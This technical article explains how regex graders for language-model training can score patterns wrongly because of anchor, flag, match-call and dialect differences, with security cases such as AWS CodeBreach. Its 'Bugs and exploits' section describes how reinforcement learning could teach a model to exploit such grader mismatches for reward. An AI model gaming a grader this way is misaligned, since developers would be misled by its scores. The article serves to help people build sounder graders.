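# Anchor, flag and dialect mismatches in regex verification

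## What a regex grader checks and what it leaves unchecked

A regular expression, or regex, is a line of symbols that describes a set of strings (sequences of characters). Programmers use regexes to find text and to check input, for instance to make sure that a form field contains a postcode and nothing else. A developer who trains or tests a language model on writing regexes can score its answer with a regex grader, a program that runs the model's regex on some strings it should accept and some it should reject.

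The same regex can accept different strings in Python and JavaScript, or in two functions of the same Python library, and a single flag can also change which strings it accepts. A regex may therefore pass every test in the grader and still accept the wrong strings in the program that uses it.

### How a pattern describes a set of strings

The text of a regex, without the settings or the function that runs it, is the pattern. The software that runs a pattern on a string is the engine. A regular expression "specifies a set of strings that matches it", according to the Python documentation's *re — Regular expression operations*, and most of the notation consists of ways to build larger sets out of smaller ones. In the syntax of `re`, Python's standard engine, the basic pieces look like this:

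| Piece | Example | Complete strings that it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary characters | `last` | last |
| Class (one character out of several) | `[amk]` | a, m, k |
| Classes with ranges | `[0-5][0-9]` | 00 to 59 |
| Shorthand for a class | `\d` | any single digit |
| Repetition, zero or more | `ab*` | a, ab, abb, and so on |
| Repetition, one or more | `ab+` | ab, abb, and so on |
| Repetition, fixed count | `a{6}` | aaaaaa |

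A vertical bar separates alternatives, so `ab|de` matches ab or de. Parentheses group part of a pattern, and alternatives often need them because the bar otherwise splits the whole pattern. For example, `^ab|de$` matches any string that starts with ab or ends with de, whereas `^(ab|de)$` matches only the whole string ab or de.

In that example, `^` and `$` are anchors, which match a position without consuming any characters. `^` matches the start of the string and `$` matches the end (in Python, also the position just before a final newline). Whether a pattern needs anchors depends on the match call, the function that applies it. A search, such as Python's `re.search`, succeeds if the pattern matches anywhere in the string, while a full match, such as `re.fullmatch`, requires the pattern to consume the whole string. The pattern `\d{5}` finds five digits inside 123456, so a search accepts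 that string and a full match rejects it.

### From pattern to reward

A typical grader works in four steps:

1. It takes the pattern out of the model's reply.
2. It compiles the pattern, which means that the engine parses the text and prepares it for matching. A pattern with invalid syntax raises an error here.
3. It runs the compiled pattern on each positive string (one that the pattern should accept) and each negative string (one that it should reject).
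4. It compares the results with the labels and turns them into a score, which in training serves as the reward.

If a grader gives credit for each correct result and treats a compile error as "no match", a pattern that doesn't compile gets credit for every string it was supposed to reject. A grader that gives credit only if all results are correct avoids this, as long as the tests include at least one string that should match.

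*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) describes a working grader of this kind in a suite of training tasks for language models. The generator builds a random target pattern, then samples positive strings from it and negative strings from other random patterns, discarding any negatives that match the target. The scoring function rewards perfect classification of the strings and, once a pattern reaches 100% accuracy, subtracts a length penalty so that shorter patterns score higher.

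In one of their printed examples, the sample answer is right or wrong depending on whether the grader uses a full match or a search, a choice the prompt does not mention. The prompt asks for a regex that matches all the positive strings and none of the negative ones, and the sample answer is `(([9-a])+?)`. In character-code order, the range from 9 to a covers the digit 9, some punctuation, the capital letters and the letter a. A full match rejects the negative string 7Ts because 7 lies outside the range, but a search accepts it because T lies inside. *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026), a later paper on the suite, warns in general terms that "mismatches between a problem's natural-language presentation and its formal specification may persist".

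Test strings often come from a simple procedure. *ReSyn* (2026), which presents a system for inferring regexes from examples, generates up to 10 positive strings per regex and makes the negatives by randomly inserting, deleting and substituting characters in the positives. These edits readily produce a string that is one character too long, but they can produce a valid string followed by a newline, or one containing a digit from another script, only if they draw from a character set that includes those characters. Labeling strings as positive or negative also doesn't determine whether the grader should require a full match or accept a partial one. *Is Reuse All You Need?* (2025), which compares ways to obtain regexes, had to sort test suites into those with a fully matched positive string and those with a partially matched one.

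In some graders, such as an evaluation rule in the Oumi toolkit, the developer instead supplies the pattern and the model supplies the text. The developer can review that one pattern carefully, whereas model-written patterns change with every answer. Oumi's rule also stores the match mode and the flags as explicit settings beside the pattern, which is worth copying.

### Set-ups, mismatches and loopholes

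The result of a regex match depends partly on the set-up, which consists of the engine, its version, the match call and the flags. Flags are settings, given inside or outside the pattern, that change the pattern's meaning. For example, one flag makes the match ignore case.

The engine matters because each engine has its own dialect, the syntax and meaning it gives to patterns. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that requires patterns in the syntax of pyformlang, a Python library for formal languages, and forbids anchors, square brackets and curly brackets. In that syntax `+` means "or", so `a+b` accepts the two strings a and b. In Python's `re`, the same pattern means one or more a's followed by a b, so under a full match it accepts neither string.

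The Python version is easier to overlook. In another task of the 2025 suite, Lacombe and colleagues give the pattern `\.?T?+`. It ends in `?+`, a possessive quantifier, which is a form of repetition that never gives up characters it has matched. According to the Python documentation, Python supports possessive quantifiers only from version 3.11, so older versions cannot compile the pattern.

Let A(p, s) be the set of strings that pattern p accepts under set-up s, with A(p, s) empty if p does not compile. The grader runs p under set-up g, and some program will use p under set-up t, the deployment target. A mismatch is a string that belongs to exactly one of A(p, g) and A(p, t). The pattern and the string together form a difference witness. Many mismatches are harmless because a test catches them or the string never turns up. A mismatch becomes a loophole when the tests do not expose it, usually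 because they do not contain the string, and the pattern still receives full reward.

Suppose a model must write a pattern that accepts only strings of exactly five ASCII digits (0 to 9). The positive test strings are 12345 and 00000, and the negative ones are 1234, 123456 and 12a45. The model answers `^\d{5}$`, and the grader calls Python's `re.search` with no flags.

Both positives pass, since each consists of five digits between the start and the end. The string 1234 fails for want of a fifth digit. In 123456 the engine matches five digits, finds a 6 where `$` requires the end, and cannot begin any later because `^` ties it to the start. In 12a45 the letter a is not a digit. The pattern therefore gets five results out of five right and earns full reward. It would earn the same with `re.fullmatch`, or in JavaScript, so the score gives no hint as to which of these set-ups the pattern suits.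 It also leaves several questions open:

- Does the target accept 12345 followed by a newline? Python's `re.search` does, while JavaScript does not.
- Does `\d` mean only 0 to 9? For ordinary Python text strings it covers every decimal digit in Unicode, including Arabic and Devanagari digits, unless the program sets the ASCII flag.
- Will the target set a flag that makes `^` and `$` match at every line, so that one good line is enough for a long text to pass?
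- Does the target's dialect give `\d` and `{5}` the same meaning, or any meaning?
- Does the pattern accept the other valid strings? There are 10⁵ = 100,000 strings of five digits, and the tests contain two of them.

The last question has nothing to do with set-ups. The pattern `^(12345|00000)$` also passes all five tests, and it is useless under every set-up. More positive strings would expose it. (A length penalty also works against it, since it takes 15 characters where `^\d{5}$` takes seven.)

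Missing test strings and mismatches need different fixes. If the grader and target both run `re.search` under the same version and flags, both wrongly accept 12345 with a newline, and the developer can catch the error by adding that string to the negatives. If the grader runs JavaScript and the target runs Python, adding the string doesn't help, because JavaScript rejects it and the test passes, while Python still accepts it in deployment. Only a run under the target's set-up would expose the difference.

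### What a wrong result costs

How much harm a mismatch does depends on what the pattern is used for. A mismatch can cause a wrong accept, where the pattern accepts a string it should reject, or a wrong reject, where it rejects a string it should accept.

In an allowlist, a list of permitted inputs, the dangerous error is accepting an input that should be rejected. *Regular Expression without Anchors*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, describes a PHP program that checks the name of a language file with the pattern `[A-Za-z0-9]+` and loads the file if the check succeeds. The programmer expected names like "english", but the check searches for a match anywhere in the string. It accepts `../../etc/passwd` because that string contains letters, so an attacker can use it to reach a file outside the intended folder.

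A flaw in Jupyter Server, the back end of a popular notebook program for data analysis, is closer to the grader's problem. The server let an administrator supply a pattern for the web domains it should trust. According to CIRCL's *Regular Expression without Anchors*, versions up to 2.17.0 applied that pattern with `re.match`, which requires a match at the start of the string but not at the end. A pattern meant for trusted.example.com therefore also accepted trusted.example.com.evil.com. An administrator who tested the pattern with `re.fullmatch`, which requires the whole string to match, would have seen it reject the hostile domain and missed the flaw in the server.

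A blocklist reverses the consequences of wrong accepts and wrong rejects. Its pattern describes forbidden inputs, so a wrong reject, where the pattern fails to match one of them, lets that input through. CWE's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs* shows a Java function that tries to stop attackers from planting code in a web page by removing the word "script". It looks only for lower-case letters, so a tag in capitals survives. In May 2026 Vulners, a database of security flaws, listed a similar failure in CarrierWave, a Ruby library for file uploads. The library read blocked content types as patterns without escaping their special characters. As a pattern, `image/svg+xml` matches one or more g's before "xml" and doesn't match a literal plus sign, so it misses the content type it names.

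In an allowlist, a wrong reject usually means that an honest user has to try again, and in a blocklist a wrong accept has much the same effect. A score that counts correct results treats wrong rejects and wrong accepts alike, so the grader's developer has to know how the pattern will be used before deciding which errors a passing score must rule out. *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation*, a guide from the open-source security group OpenSSF, tells developers who take a regex from the Internet to translate it to their own platform. The same advice applies to a regex from a language model.

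### Bugs and exploits

The errors described so far are accidental. A model writes `\d` for a digit because programmers do, but in the target dialect `\d` matches more characters than the task calls for. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can change this. In this kind of training, a model samples several answers to a prompt, and a program checks each answer and gives it a reward, often 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

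If a kind of faulty pattern gets more reward than the alternatives, the policy (the model being trained) will produce more of it. Training has then selected an exploit that nobody intended. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, separates random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. Of the two, a policy can learn to trigger only the systematic errors. Regex mismatches are systematic because an engine with a fixed configuration always gives the same result for the same pattern and string, and they are triggered by symbols as common as `$` and `\d`.

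Even when the trigger is common, training won't favor the looser pattern unless it earns more reward. `^\d{5}$` and `^[0-9]{5}$` both pass all five tests, so if each earns a reward of 1, the reward does not favor the looser one. A length penalty changes this. Under a full-match grader the anchors are redundant, so `\d{5}`, at five characters, earns more than `^[0-9]{5}$`, at ten. If the deployment target then runs a search, the shorter pattern accepts any text with five digits in a row. This argument rests on incentives, not observed results. Lacombe and colleagues, whose regex task rewards short patterns, report no reinforcement learning results in their 2026 paper, although policies have learned to exploit other kinds of grader. A bug and a learned exploit can produce the same pattern, but a developer can look for signs of learning by counting how often the model writes such patterns before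 and after training.

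## Choosing between search and full match

The match call is the first choice to make in a grader, because it determines whether `\d{5}` means "contains five digits in a row" or "consists of exactly five digits". Nearly every regex library offers a search, and some also offer a full match. Python and Java also have a prefix match, which must begin at the start of the string but can stop before the end.

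### What each call requires

The table shows how the common calls treat two strings that are one character too long. The pattern is `[0-9]{5}` instead of `\d{5}` because POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems, does not define `\d`.

| Language or tool | Call | Where the match must lie | 123456 | x12345 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | `re.search` | anywhere | accepts | accepts |
| Python | `re.match` | from the start | accepts | rejects |
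| Python | `re.fullmatch` | whole string | rejects | rejects |
| Java | `find` | anywhere | accepts | accepts |
| Java | `lookingAt` | from the start | accepts | rejects |
| Java | `matches` | whole string | rejects | rejects |
| JavaScript | `test` | anywhere | accepts | accepts |
| PHP | `preg_match` | anywhere | accepts | accepts |
| Go | `MatchString` | anywhere | accepts | accepts |
| C with POSIX | `regexec` | anywhere | accepts | accepts |
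| Command line | `grep -E` | anywhere in a line | accepts | accepts |
| Command line | `grep -E -x` | whole line | rejects | rejects |

Only `re.fullmatch`, Java's `matches` and `grep -x` require a full match, but `grep -x` tests each line separately and succeeds if any line matches. A shell script that uses `grep -x` to check a form field for five digits therefore accepts a ten-line text if one line consists of five digits. JavaScript, PHP and Go have no full-match call, so programs in those languages need anchors in the pattern.

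A function with "match" in its name may not require the whole string to match. Go's *regexp* (2026) says `MatchString` reports whether the string contains any match, so `foo.*` succeeds on "seafood". PHP's *preg_match* and MDN's *RegExp.prototype.test()*, a page in Mozilla's reference for web developers, also describe searches. In Java, according to Android Developers' *Matcher*, `matches` tests the entire input and `lookingAt` tests only the beginning. Dev.java's *The Matcher Class* tries both with the pattern `foo` on an input of f followed by a long row of o's, and only `lookingAt` succeeds.

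Python's `re.match` follows neither convention. Python 3.15 adds a clearer name for it, `re.prefixmatch`, and the release notes recommend that name for new code, explaining that most other languages use "match" for what Python calls search. `re.match` still works and triggers no warning. *Soft-deprecating re.match()*, a post by Hugo van Kemenade, who contributed to the change, includes a setting for the code checker Ruff that flags every use of `re.match` in a project. This setting is useful for a grader's code because a grader should use a prefix match only if the deployment target does.

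A blog post, *Python: use re.prefixmatch() instead of re.match() from Python 3.15* (2026), shows how easy it is to use a prefix match where a full match is needed. Its example function checks six-digit train numbers by calling `match` with the pattern `\d{6}`, so it accepts "345071-in-abbey-wood". The post recommends `fullmatch`, but the code it presents as corrected still calls `match` and has the same bug.

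*CWE-777*, MITRE's catalogue entry on missing anchors and the source of the PHP language-file example, contains a similar slip. A second example, in Python, checks an IP address before passing it to the network tool ping. The entry warns that an attacker can put 0x in front of the address, which makes ping read 0x63.63.63.63 as 99.63.63.63. A search would skip the 0x and accept this string, but the code calls `match`, which has to start at the 0. The pattern requires a word boundary after each number, which is a position with a letter, digit or underscore on exactly one side. There is none between 0 and x, so `match` rejects the string. The printed code does have the weakness at the end of the string, where it accepts 63.63.63.63.example.com, which ping would look up as a domain name.

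JavaScript's `test` needs one more precaution. If the regex object has the `g` (global) flag, `test` stores the position where the last match ended and starts the next search there, even on a different string. Suppose a grader creates `/\d{5}/g` once and runs it on the five strings from the postcode-style example above, in this order:

1. 12345 matches, and the stored position becomes 5.
2. 123456 fails, because the search starts at position 5 and finds only the 6. The failure resets the position to 0.
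3. 00000 matches, and the position becomes 5 again.
4. 1234 fails, because it ends before position 5, and the position returns to 0.
5. 12a45 fails, as it should.

All five results agree with the labels, although a fresh search for `\d{5}` accepts 123456. If 00000 came directly after 12345, the same grader would reject a valid string. Leaving out the `g` flag, or creating a new regex object for each string, prevents both errors.

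### Formats that add anchors unseen

Some formats accept a pattern without showing a match call, so the developer has to check the specification to see how they apply it. JSON Schema, a language for describing which JSON documents are valid, has a `pattern` keyword for strings. Its core specification forbids implementations from treating a pattern as anchored at either end, and gives the example of `es` matching "expression". A schema with the pattern `\d{5}` therefore accepts the string `"123456"`.

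HTML has a `pattern` attribute that restricts what a user can enter in a form field, and it requires a full match. The HTML standard tells the browser to put `^(?:` before the pattern and `)$` after it and to run the result as a JavaScript regex. Here `\d{5}` rejects 123456. (The browser skips this check when the field is empty, so an empty value passes unless the form separately requires one.)

Many web applications check the same value in the browser's form and again on the server. If the server uses JSON Schema and a developer copies `\d{5}` from the form, the pattern no longer has to match the whole value. The server's check matters more for security because anyone can send data to the server without using the form. Copying `^\d{5}$` from the schema to the form causes no trouble because the form already requires a full match.

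If a prompt requests only "a regex for a five-digit field", the model has to guess which of these conventions applies. The prompt should name the format or the match call, and a task set that covers several formats should store the match call with each task.

### Four combinations of grader and target

Let F(p) be the set of strings that a pattern p accepts under a full match, and S(p) the set it accepts under a search, with the same engine, version and flags. F(p) is a subset of S(p), since a match that covers the whole string is also a match somewhere in the string. For `\d{5}`, the string 123456 is in S(p) but not in F(p). The set that p accepts under a prefix match contains F(p) and is contained in S(p).

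If 123456 is among the negative test strings, a grader and a target that each use one of these calls can combine in four ways:

| Grader | Target | Grader on 123456 | Target on 123456 | What happens to `\d{5}` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | Full match | rejects | rejects | It passes and works in use |
| Full match | Search | rejects | accepts | It passes and accepts bad input in use |
| Search | Full match | accepts | rejects | It loses credit but would have worked |
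| Search | Search | accepts | accepts | It loses credit, rightly |

The mismatch is dangerous when the grader requires a full match but the target searches. As with the JavaScript grader and the trailing newline, adding more negative strings does not help, because the grader rejects every string with extra text around the five digits.

A full match accepts fewer strings than a search because it supplies the anchors that a pattern lacks. A grader that uses one can therefore give credit to a pattern that is loose on its own. OpenSSF's guide recommends a full match wherever the platform offers one. This is sound advice for the program that validates the input, but a grader should use a full match only if that program does.

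The opposite mistake occurs when the grader searches for a match but the target program requires a full match. Suppose the task is to recognize log lines that report an error, and the model answers `error`. The grader correctly accepts "disk error on sda", but a Java program that calls `matches` rejects it because the pattern covers only five of the line's characters.

When the developer knows the target's match call, the grader should use that call. When the target is unknown, the grader can run the positive strings with a full match and the negative strings with a search. Any string that matches in full also matches in a search, and any string that a search rejects cannot match in full. A pattern that passes therefore gives the right result on every test string under a full match, a prefix match or a search, if the rest of the set-up stays the same. `^\d{5}$` passes this test, but `\d{5}`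 fails if the negatives include 123456. In tasks about finding text inside a longer line, the drawback is that the model has to write `.*error.*`, although a search needs only `error`.

### Alternatives escape the anchors

Anchors only help if they apply to the whole pattern, and a vertical bar can prevent that. The bar has the lowest precedence of all the regex operators, so the engine groups neighboring symbols, including `^` and `$`, into sequences before treating the bar as a division between them. The pattern `^ab|de$` therefore consists of two alternatives, `^ab` and `de$`, each with one anchor.

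A search with this pattern accepts "about" and "inside". Longer lists are worse because the alternatives between the first and the last have no anchor. For instance, `^cat|dog|bird$` accepts "hotdogs".

A full match hides the error. The alternative `^ab` must then match the entire string, so it accepts only "ab", and `de$` likewise accepts only "de". `^ab|de$` and `^(ab|de)$` therefore accept the same two strings. A grader that uses `re.match` exposes only part of the error. Under it, `^ab|de$` accepts "about" but rejects "inside", because the match has to begin at the first character.

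A grader that uses search can catch the error if the negative strings include one with extra text after the first alternative, one with extra text before the last, and, if there are more than two alternatives, one with extra text on both sides of a middle alternative. Random edits to the positive strings will often produce the first two kinds, but they produce the third only if they happen to insert characters at both ends.

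### Wrapping a pattern

If a language has no full-match call, a grader can build one by wrapping the pattern p as `\A(?:p)\z`. `\A` matches only at the start of the string, and `\z` only at the end. `(?:...)` is a non-capturing group, which groups its contents without storing the text they match. It makes both anchors apply to every alternative when p contains vertical bars. The HTML standard similarly puts `^(?:` before the pattern and `)$` after it, and the GNU grep manual describes the `-x` option as putting parentheses around the pattern, with `^` and `$` outside them.

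Comparing the length of an ordinary match with the length of the string can miss a full match. For example, the pattern `a|ab` can match all of `ab`, but Python's `re.match` returns only `a`. According to the Python documentation, the engine tries alternatives from left to right and does not test the second once the first has succeeded. The lengths therefore differ, and the check wrongly rejects the string. `re.fullmatch` accepts it because the unmatched `b` makes the engine go back and try the second alternative. Go also uses the first successful alternative by default. In an example from its documentation, `a(|b)` matches only the `a` in `ab`. After a call to `Longest`, which makes the engine choose the longest match at the earliest position, it matches `ab`.

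Wrapping can also fail, sometimes without an error message. One cause is verbose mode, which lets a pattern contain spaces and comments for readability. The engine ignores everything from a `#` to the end of the line. If a model answers `\d{5} # five digits`, the wrapped version is `\A(?:\d{5} # five digits)\z`. The comment now includes the closing parenthesis and the `\z`, so the pattern fails to compile and a correct answer gets no credit. If the grader adds bare anchors without a group, the result is `^\d{5} # five digits$`. This compiles, but the `$` is now part of the comment, so a search accepts 123456.

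A newline before the closing parenthesis ends the comment, so the parenthesis is no longer part of it. The grader must add the newline only in verbose mode, because in normal mode the string would have to contain it. A model can also turn on verbose mode by starting the pattern with `(?x)`. A Python grader can detect this from the compiled pattern's `flags` attribute, which combines the flags in the call with those in the pattern.

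Such inline flags cause a second failure. Wrapping the case-insensitive pattern `(?i)abc` gives `\A(?:(?i)abc)\z`, which puts the flag in the middle. Python 3.11 and later allow a flag of this form only at the start of a pattern, so the wrapped pattern fails to compile. PCRE, the engine behind PHP's `preg_match`, accepts it. In Python, the grader can move the flag into the group, as in `\A(?i:abc)\z`, or pass it to the compile function. Calling `re.fullmatch` is better because it leaves the model's pattern unchanged and also avoids the problem with comments.

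The frame also depends on symbols that some engines lack. Python accepts `\z` only from version 3.14 and needs `\Z` before that. According to OpenSSF's table of anchors, neither `\A` nor `\z` can be used in JavaScript or POSIX. Without its Unicode flags, JavaScript treats `\A` as the letter A and `\z` as the letter z, so `\A(?:\d{5})\z` rejects 12345 and accepts A12345z. The JavaScript frame is `^(?:p)$`, with multiline mode off.

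POSIX extended syntax has no non-capturing groups, which leaves `^(p)$` for anchoring a whole pattern `p`. In engines that support backreferences, the added parentheses can change what a pattern matches. For example, `(a|b)\1` matches aa or bb because `\1` repeats whatever the first group matched. In `^((a|b)\1)$`, the first group is the new outer one, so `\1` no longer refers to the a or b.

Finally, wrapping can turn an invalid pattern into a valid one. `a)|(?:b` does not compile, because its first parenthesis closes a group that never opened. Wrapped in `\A(?:` and `)\z`, it becomes `\A(?:a)|(?:b)\z`, which compiles and, in a search, accepts anything that starts with a or ends with b. The HTML standard guards against this by having the browser compile the bare pattern first and ignore it if it doesn't compile. A grader should do the same, or it may reward a pattern that the target cannot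 run.

Even when the frame works perfectly, the grader tests the wrapped pattern, not the bare one. A developer who then deploys the bare pattern in a search recreates the mismatch between a full-match grader and a searching target.

### CodeBreach

In August 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that the filters protecting four Amazon Web Services (AWS) code repositories lacked anchors. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes the flaw and what it exposed.

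AWS develops some of its software in public on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change. A proposal can trigger AWS CodeBuild, a service that builds and tests code. Building a stranger's code is risky because the code runs in an environment that holds credentials for the repository. The four projects therefore used a filter called `ACTOR_ID`, which was supposed to start a build only for trusted maintainers. The filter listed the maintainers' numeric GitHub user IDs, separated by vertical bars.

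CodeBuild's filter looked like a list, but CodeBuild applied it as a regex search, so any ID that contained a trusted ID passed. In an invented example, a filter with the trusted ID 345678 would also have let in user 912345678.

Longer IDs ending in a trusted ID were bound to appear, because GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence. Early users have short IDs, and recent ones have nine digits. The trusted IDs in all four repositories had six or seven digits. One ID in every million ends in a given six-digit number, so at Wiz's estimate of about 200,000 new IDs a day, a match for a six-digit ID would appear about every five days.

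The repositories were:

- `aws-sdk-js-v3`, the toolkit that JavaScript programs use to work with AWS
- `aws-lc`, a general-purpose cryptography library
- `amazon-corretto-crypto-provider`, a cryptography package for Java
- `awslabs/open-data-registry`, a registry of public datasets

Wiz demonstrated the flaw on the JavaScript toolkit and gained administrator rights over its repository. The AWS Console, where customers manage their cloud accounts, also uses that toolkit. Wiz argued that an attacker could have threatened every AWS account by slipping malicious code into a release. The researchers stopped before doing this and reported the flaw on August 25, 2025. AWS met them the same day. On August 27 it anchored the filters and revoked the exposed access token, and in September it strengthened credential protection in the build environment. Both companies made the case public on January 15,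 2026.

AWS's bulletin, *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), confirmed that the filters could have given an outsider administrative permissions, but attributed this to the configuration of the four projects and not to a fault in CodeBuild. According to the bulletin, the research introduced no inappropriate code and did not affect any customer. AWS also checked its other open-source repositories for the same mistake and searched its logs, where it found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw. AWS and Wiz agree on the cause, but Wiz stresses what an attacker could have done, and AWS the lack of evidence that anyone did.

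InfoQ's *Two Missing Characters*, a news report on the case, takes its title from Wiz's remark that the filter lacked only two characters, `^` and `$`. Adding them is enough only if the filter holds a single ID. With two IDs, `^345678|456789$` would still admit 345678901, which begins with the first ID, and 912456789, which ends with the second. The safe form, `^(345678|456789)$`, groups the IDs in parentheses so that both anchors apply to each one.

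Suppose a model had written the original filter and a grader had tested it with the trusted IDs as positives and unrelated user IDs as negatives. The filter would have passed under both search and full match. If the negatives had also included 912345678, a grader using search would have caught the flaw, but a grader using full match would still have given the filter full reward.

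## Deciding where the string ends: dollar signs, newlines and multiline mode

A program that searches depends on the pattern's anchors to reject extra text, and the `$` in `^\d{5}$` does only part of that work. In Python, PHP, Perl, Java and .NET it matches at the end of the string and also just before a newline that ends the string, so a search accepts five digits followed by a newline. A dollar with this meaning is permissive, and one that matches only at the very end is strict. (In the test strings below, `\n` stands for a single newline character, so `12345\n` has six characters.)

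A permissive `$` matches before a trailing newline without consuming it. In `12345\n` the matched text is `12345`, so a program that uses the matched text gets only the five digits. But a validator usually checks the string and then passes on the original, including the newline.

### Why the dollar has several meanings

In POSIX, `^` matches the start of the string and `$` matches the end. If a pattern is compiled with the `REG_NEWLINE` flag of `regcomp`, `^` also matches after every newline and `$` before every newline. This helps text editors search many lines at once.

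Perl changed the default so that `$` also matches before a final newline, because a line read from a file keeps its newline. Keeping the newline makes loops simple, since a blank line would otherwise arrive as an empty string, which Perl counts as false, and could end the loop early. But with a strict dollar, `^\d+$` would fail on almost every line of a file of numbers. With Perl's rule, it matches both `123` and `123\n`, the example regular-expressions.info uses to explain the rule.

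OpenSSF points out in its history of the problem that, under `REG_NEWLINE`, POSIX had no symbol left for the start or end of the whole string. Perl filled this gap by adding `\A`, `\Z` and `\z`, which keep their meaning when `^` and `$` match at every line.

PCRE, a library first written in 1997 for the Exim mail server, let other programs use Perl's notation, including its rule that `$` can match before a final newline as well as at the very end of the string. PHP uses PCRE, and Python, Java and .NET adopted the same rule in their own engines.

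JavaScript and RE2 did not adopt the rule. JavaScript's dollar is strict, although its specification describes its regexes as modeled on those of Perl 5. RE2 is a library that Russ Cox released in 2010 to avoid the very slow matches that some patterns cause in Perl-style engines. Its dollar is also strict, which OpenSSF's history presents as a deliberate departure from PCRE. Go's standard library uses RE2's syntax.

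Perl programmers also complained about the rule. A slide in the Perl course *Regular Expression Mastery* says Perl 6 will "fix this mess" by making `$` the end of the string and `$$` the end of a line. Perl 6 became a separate language, Raku, and Perl 5 still lets `$` match before a final newline.

Reference works often get the rule wrong. In 2024 OpenSSF found that MITRE's catalogue entry on permissive regexes recommended `$` for the end of a string in Perl, and that a Tutorialspoint page made the same mistake about Python. Experienced programmers miss it too. In a 2020 PHP bug report, a user who had written PHP for many years tried to replace everything from an A to the end of the string `A\n` with an X and was surprised to get `X\n`. A maintainer closed the report as "not a bug". A language model that learned regexes from tutorials and old code has probably picked up the habit of writing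 `$` for "end of string" in every dialect.

### What each dialect accepts

In multiline mode, the dollar in all these dialects matches at the end of the string and before every line end. The dialects differ in where the dollar matches by default, how a program turns multiline mode on, and which characters end a line.

| Dialect | `$` by default | Multiline mode | Symbol for the true end | Line ends |
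|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python `re` | permissive | `re.MULTILINE` | `\Z`, and `\z` from 3.14 | `\n` |
| PCRE2 | permissive | `PCRE2_MULTILINE` | `\z` | configurable, often `\n` |
| PHP | permissive | `m` | `\z` | `\n` |
| Perl | permissive | `m` | `\z` | `\n` |
| Java | permissive | `MULTILINE` | `\z` | `\n`, `\r`, `\r\n` and three Unicode characters |
| .NET | permissive | `RegexOptions.Multiline` | `\z` | `\n` |
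| Ruby | matches at every line | always on | `\z` | `\n` |
| JavaScript | strict | `m` | `$` without `m` | `\n`, `\r` and two Unicode characters |
| Go | strict | `(?m)` | `\z` | `\n` |
| Rust (`regex` library) | strict | `(?m)` | `\z` | `\n` |
| POSIX | strict | `REG_NEWLINE` | `$` without `REG_NEWLINE` | `\n` |

PCRE2, the current version of PCRE, can also restrict the dollar sign to the very end of the string. According to the manual page from PCRE2 (2024), a program does this by setting `PCRE2_DOLLAR_ENDONLY` when it compiles the pattern. In PHP, the same option is the letter `D` after the pattern, so `/^\d{5}$/D` rejects `12345\n`. The option has no effect in multiline mode and doesn't change `\Z`, according to both the manual page and PHP's *Anchors*.

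A grader can easily lose the `D` flag because it sits outside the pattern. Suppose a model answers a PHP task with `/^\d{5}$/D`, and the grader removes the slashes and the flag before it runs the pattern in Python. Without `D`, `$` also matches just before a final newline, so the pattern accepts `12345\n`. If that string is among the negatives, a correct answer loses credit.

In C programs, the dollar's behavior depends on how the program calls the regex library, and "POSIX" describes only one way to call it. *The Match-end-of-line Operator ($)*, from the GNU regex library's manual, describes a dollar that matches before any newline, so `foo$` matches the start of `foo\nbar`. The dollar behaves this way when a program compiles patterns through the library's own GNU functions. When the program calls `regcomp` without `REG_NEWLINE`, the dollar matches only at the end of the string.

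### One pattern under five set-ups

The table shows how `^\d{5}$` behaves when the task is to accept exactly five digits and nothing else. Only the string in the first column should pass.

| Set-up | `12345` | `12345\n` | `12345\nx` | `x\n12345` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python `re.search` | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Python `re.fullmatch` | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Python `re.search` with `re.MULTILINE` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
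| JavaScript `test`, no flags | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Ruby `match?` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

In the string `12345\n`, Python's `re.search` matches the five digits and succeeds because `$` matches just before a newline that ends the string. `re.fullmatch` fails because it must match the whole string, and nothing in the pattern can consume the newline. In JavaScript, `$` does not match before the newline unless the `m` flag is set.

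The string `12345\nx` also has a newline after the digits, but an x follows it, so the permissive dollar does not match. The string does match in multiline mode, because the digits fill the first line. So does `x\n12345`, where the digits fill the second line, because multiline mode lets `^` match after the newline. Without any flag, Ruby gives the same results as Python's multiline search.

A permissive dollar excuses only one newline. Python's search rejects `12345\n\n`, because the newline after the digits is not the last character.

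These strings also catch patterns that someone has repaired at only one end. In Ruby, `\A\d{5}$` rejects `x\n12345` but accepts `12345\nx`, and `^\d{5}\z` does the reverse. A test suite with only one of the two strings would miss one of these patterns.

### One good line is enough

Multiline mode lets through more invalid strings than a permissive dollar does. The permissive dollar accepts only one extra string for each valid one, which is the same text followed by a newline. In multiline mode, an attacker can put any text on the other lines as long as one line is valid.

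Ruby programmers run into this most often because `^` and `$` always match at line boundaries in Ruby. *Regexp Anchors in Ruby* (2013) shows that `/^username$/` matches the string `some injection\nusername`, while `/\Ausername\z/` correctly rejects it. The security scanner CodeQL has a rule for this mistake, *Badly anchored regular expression*, with a security severity of 7.8 out of 10. The rule's example is a function that is supposed to accept only digits but checks its input with `/^[0-9]+$/`. OpenSSF also cites the Ruby on Rails security guide, which calls the mistake "a common pitfall", and Brakeman, a Rails scanner that warns about it.

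Ruby's `m` flag makes the dot match newlines and has no effect on `^` and `$`. The inline form `(?m)` therefore has a different meaning in Ruby than in Python, PCRE2, Java and Go, where it turns on multiline mode.

In most dialects, a pattern can turn on multiline mode itself. If a model outputs `(?m)^\d{5}$`, a Python search accepts all four strings in the table above even though the grader's code sets no flag. A model might well add `(?m)` if the prompt lists the example strings one per line, since the list looks like multiline text. Testing with a search reveals the problem only if the negatives include a string with both a valid line and an invalid one.

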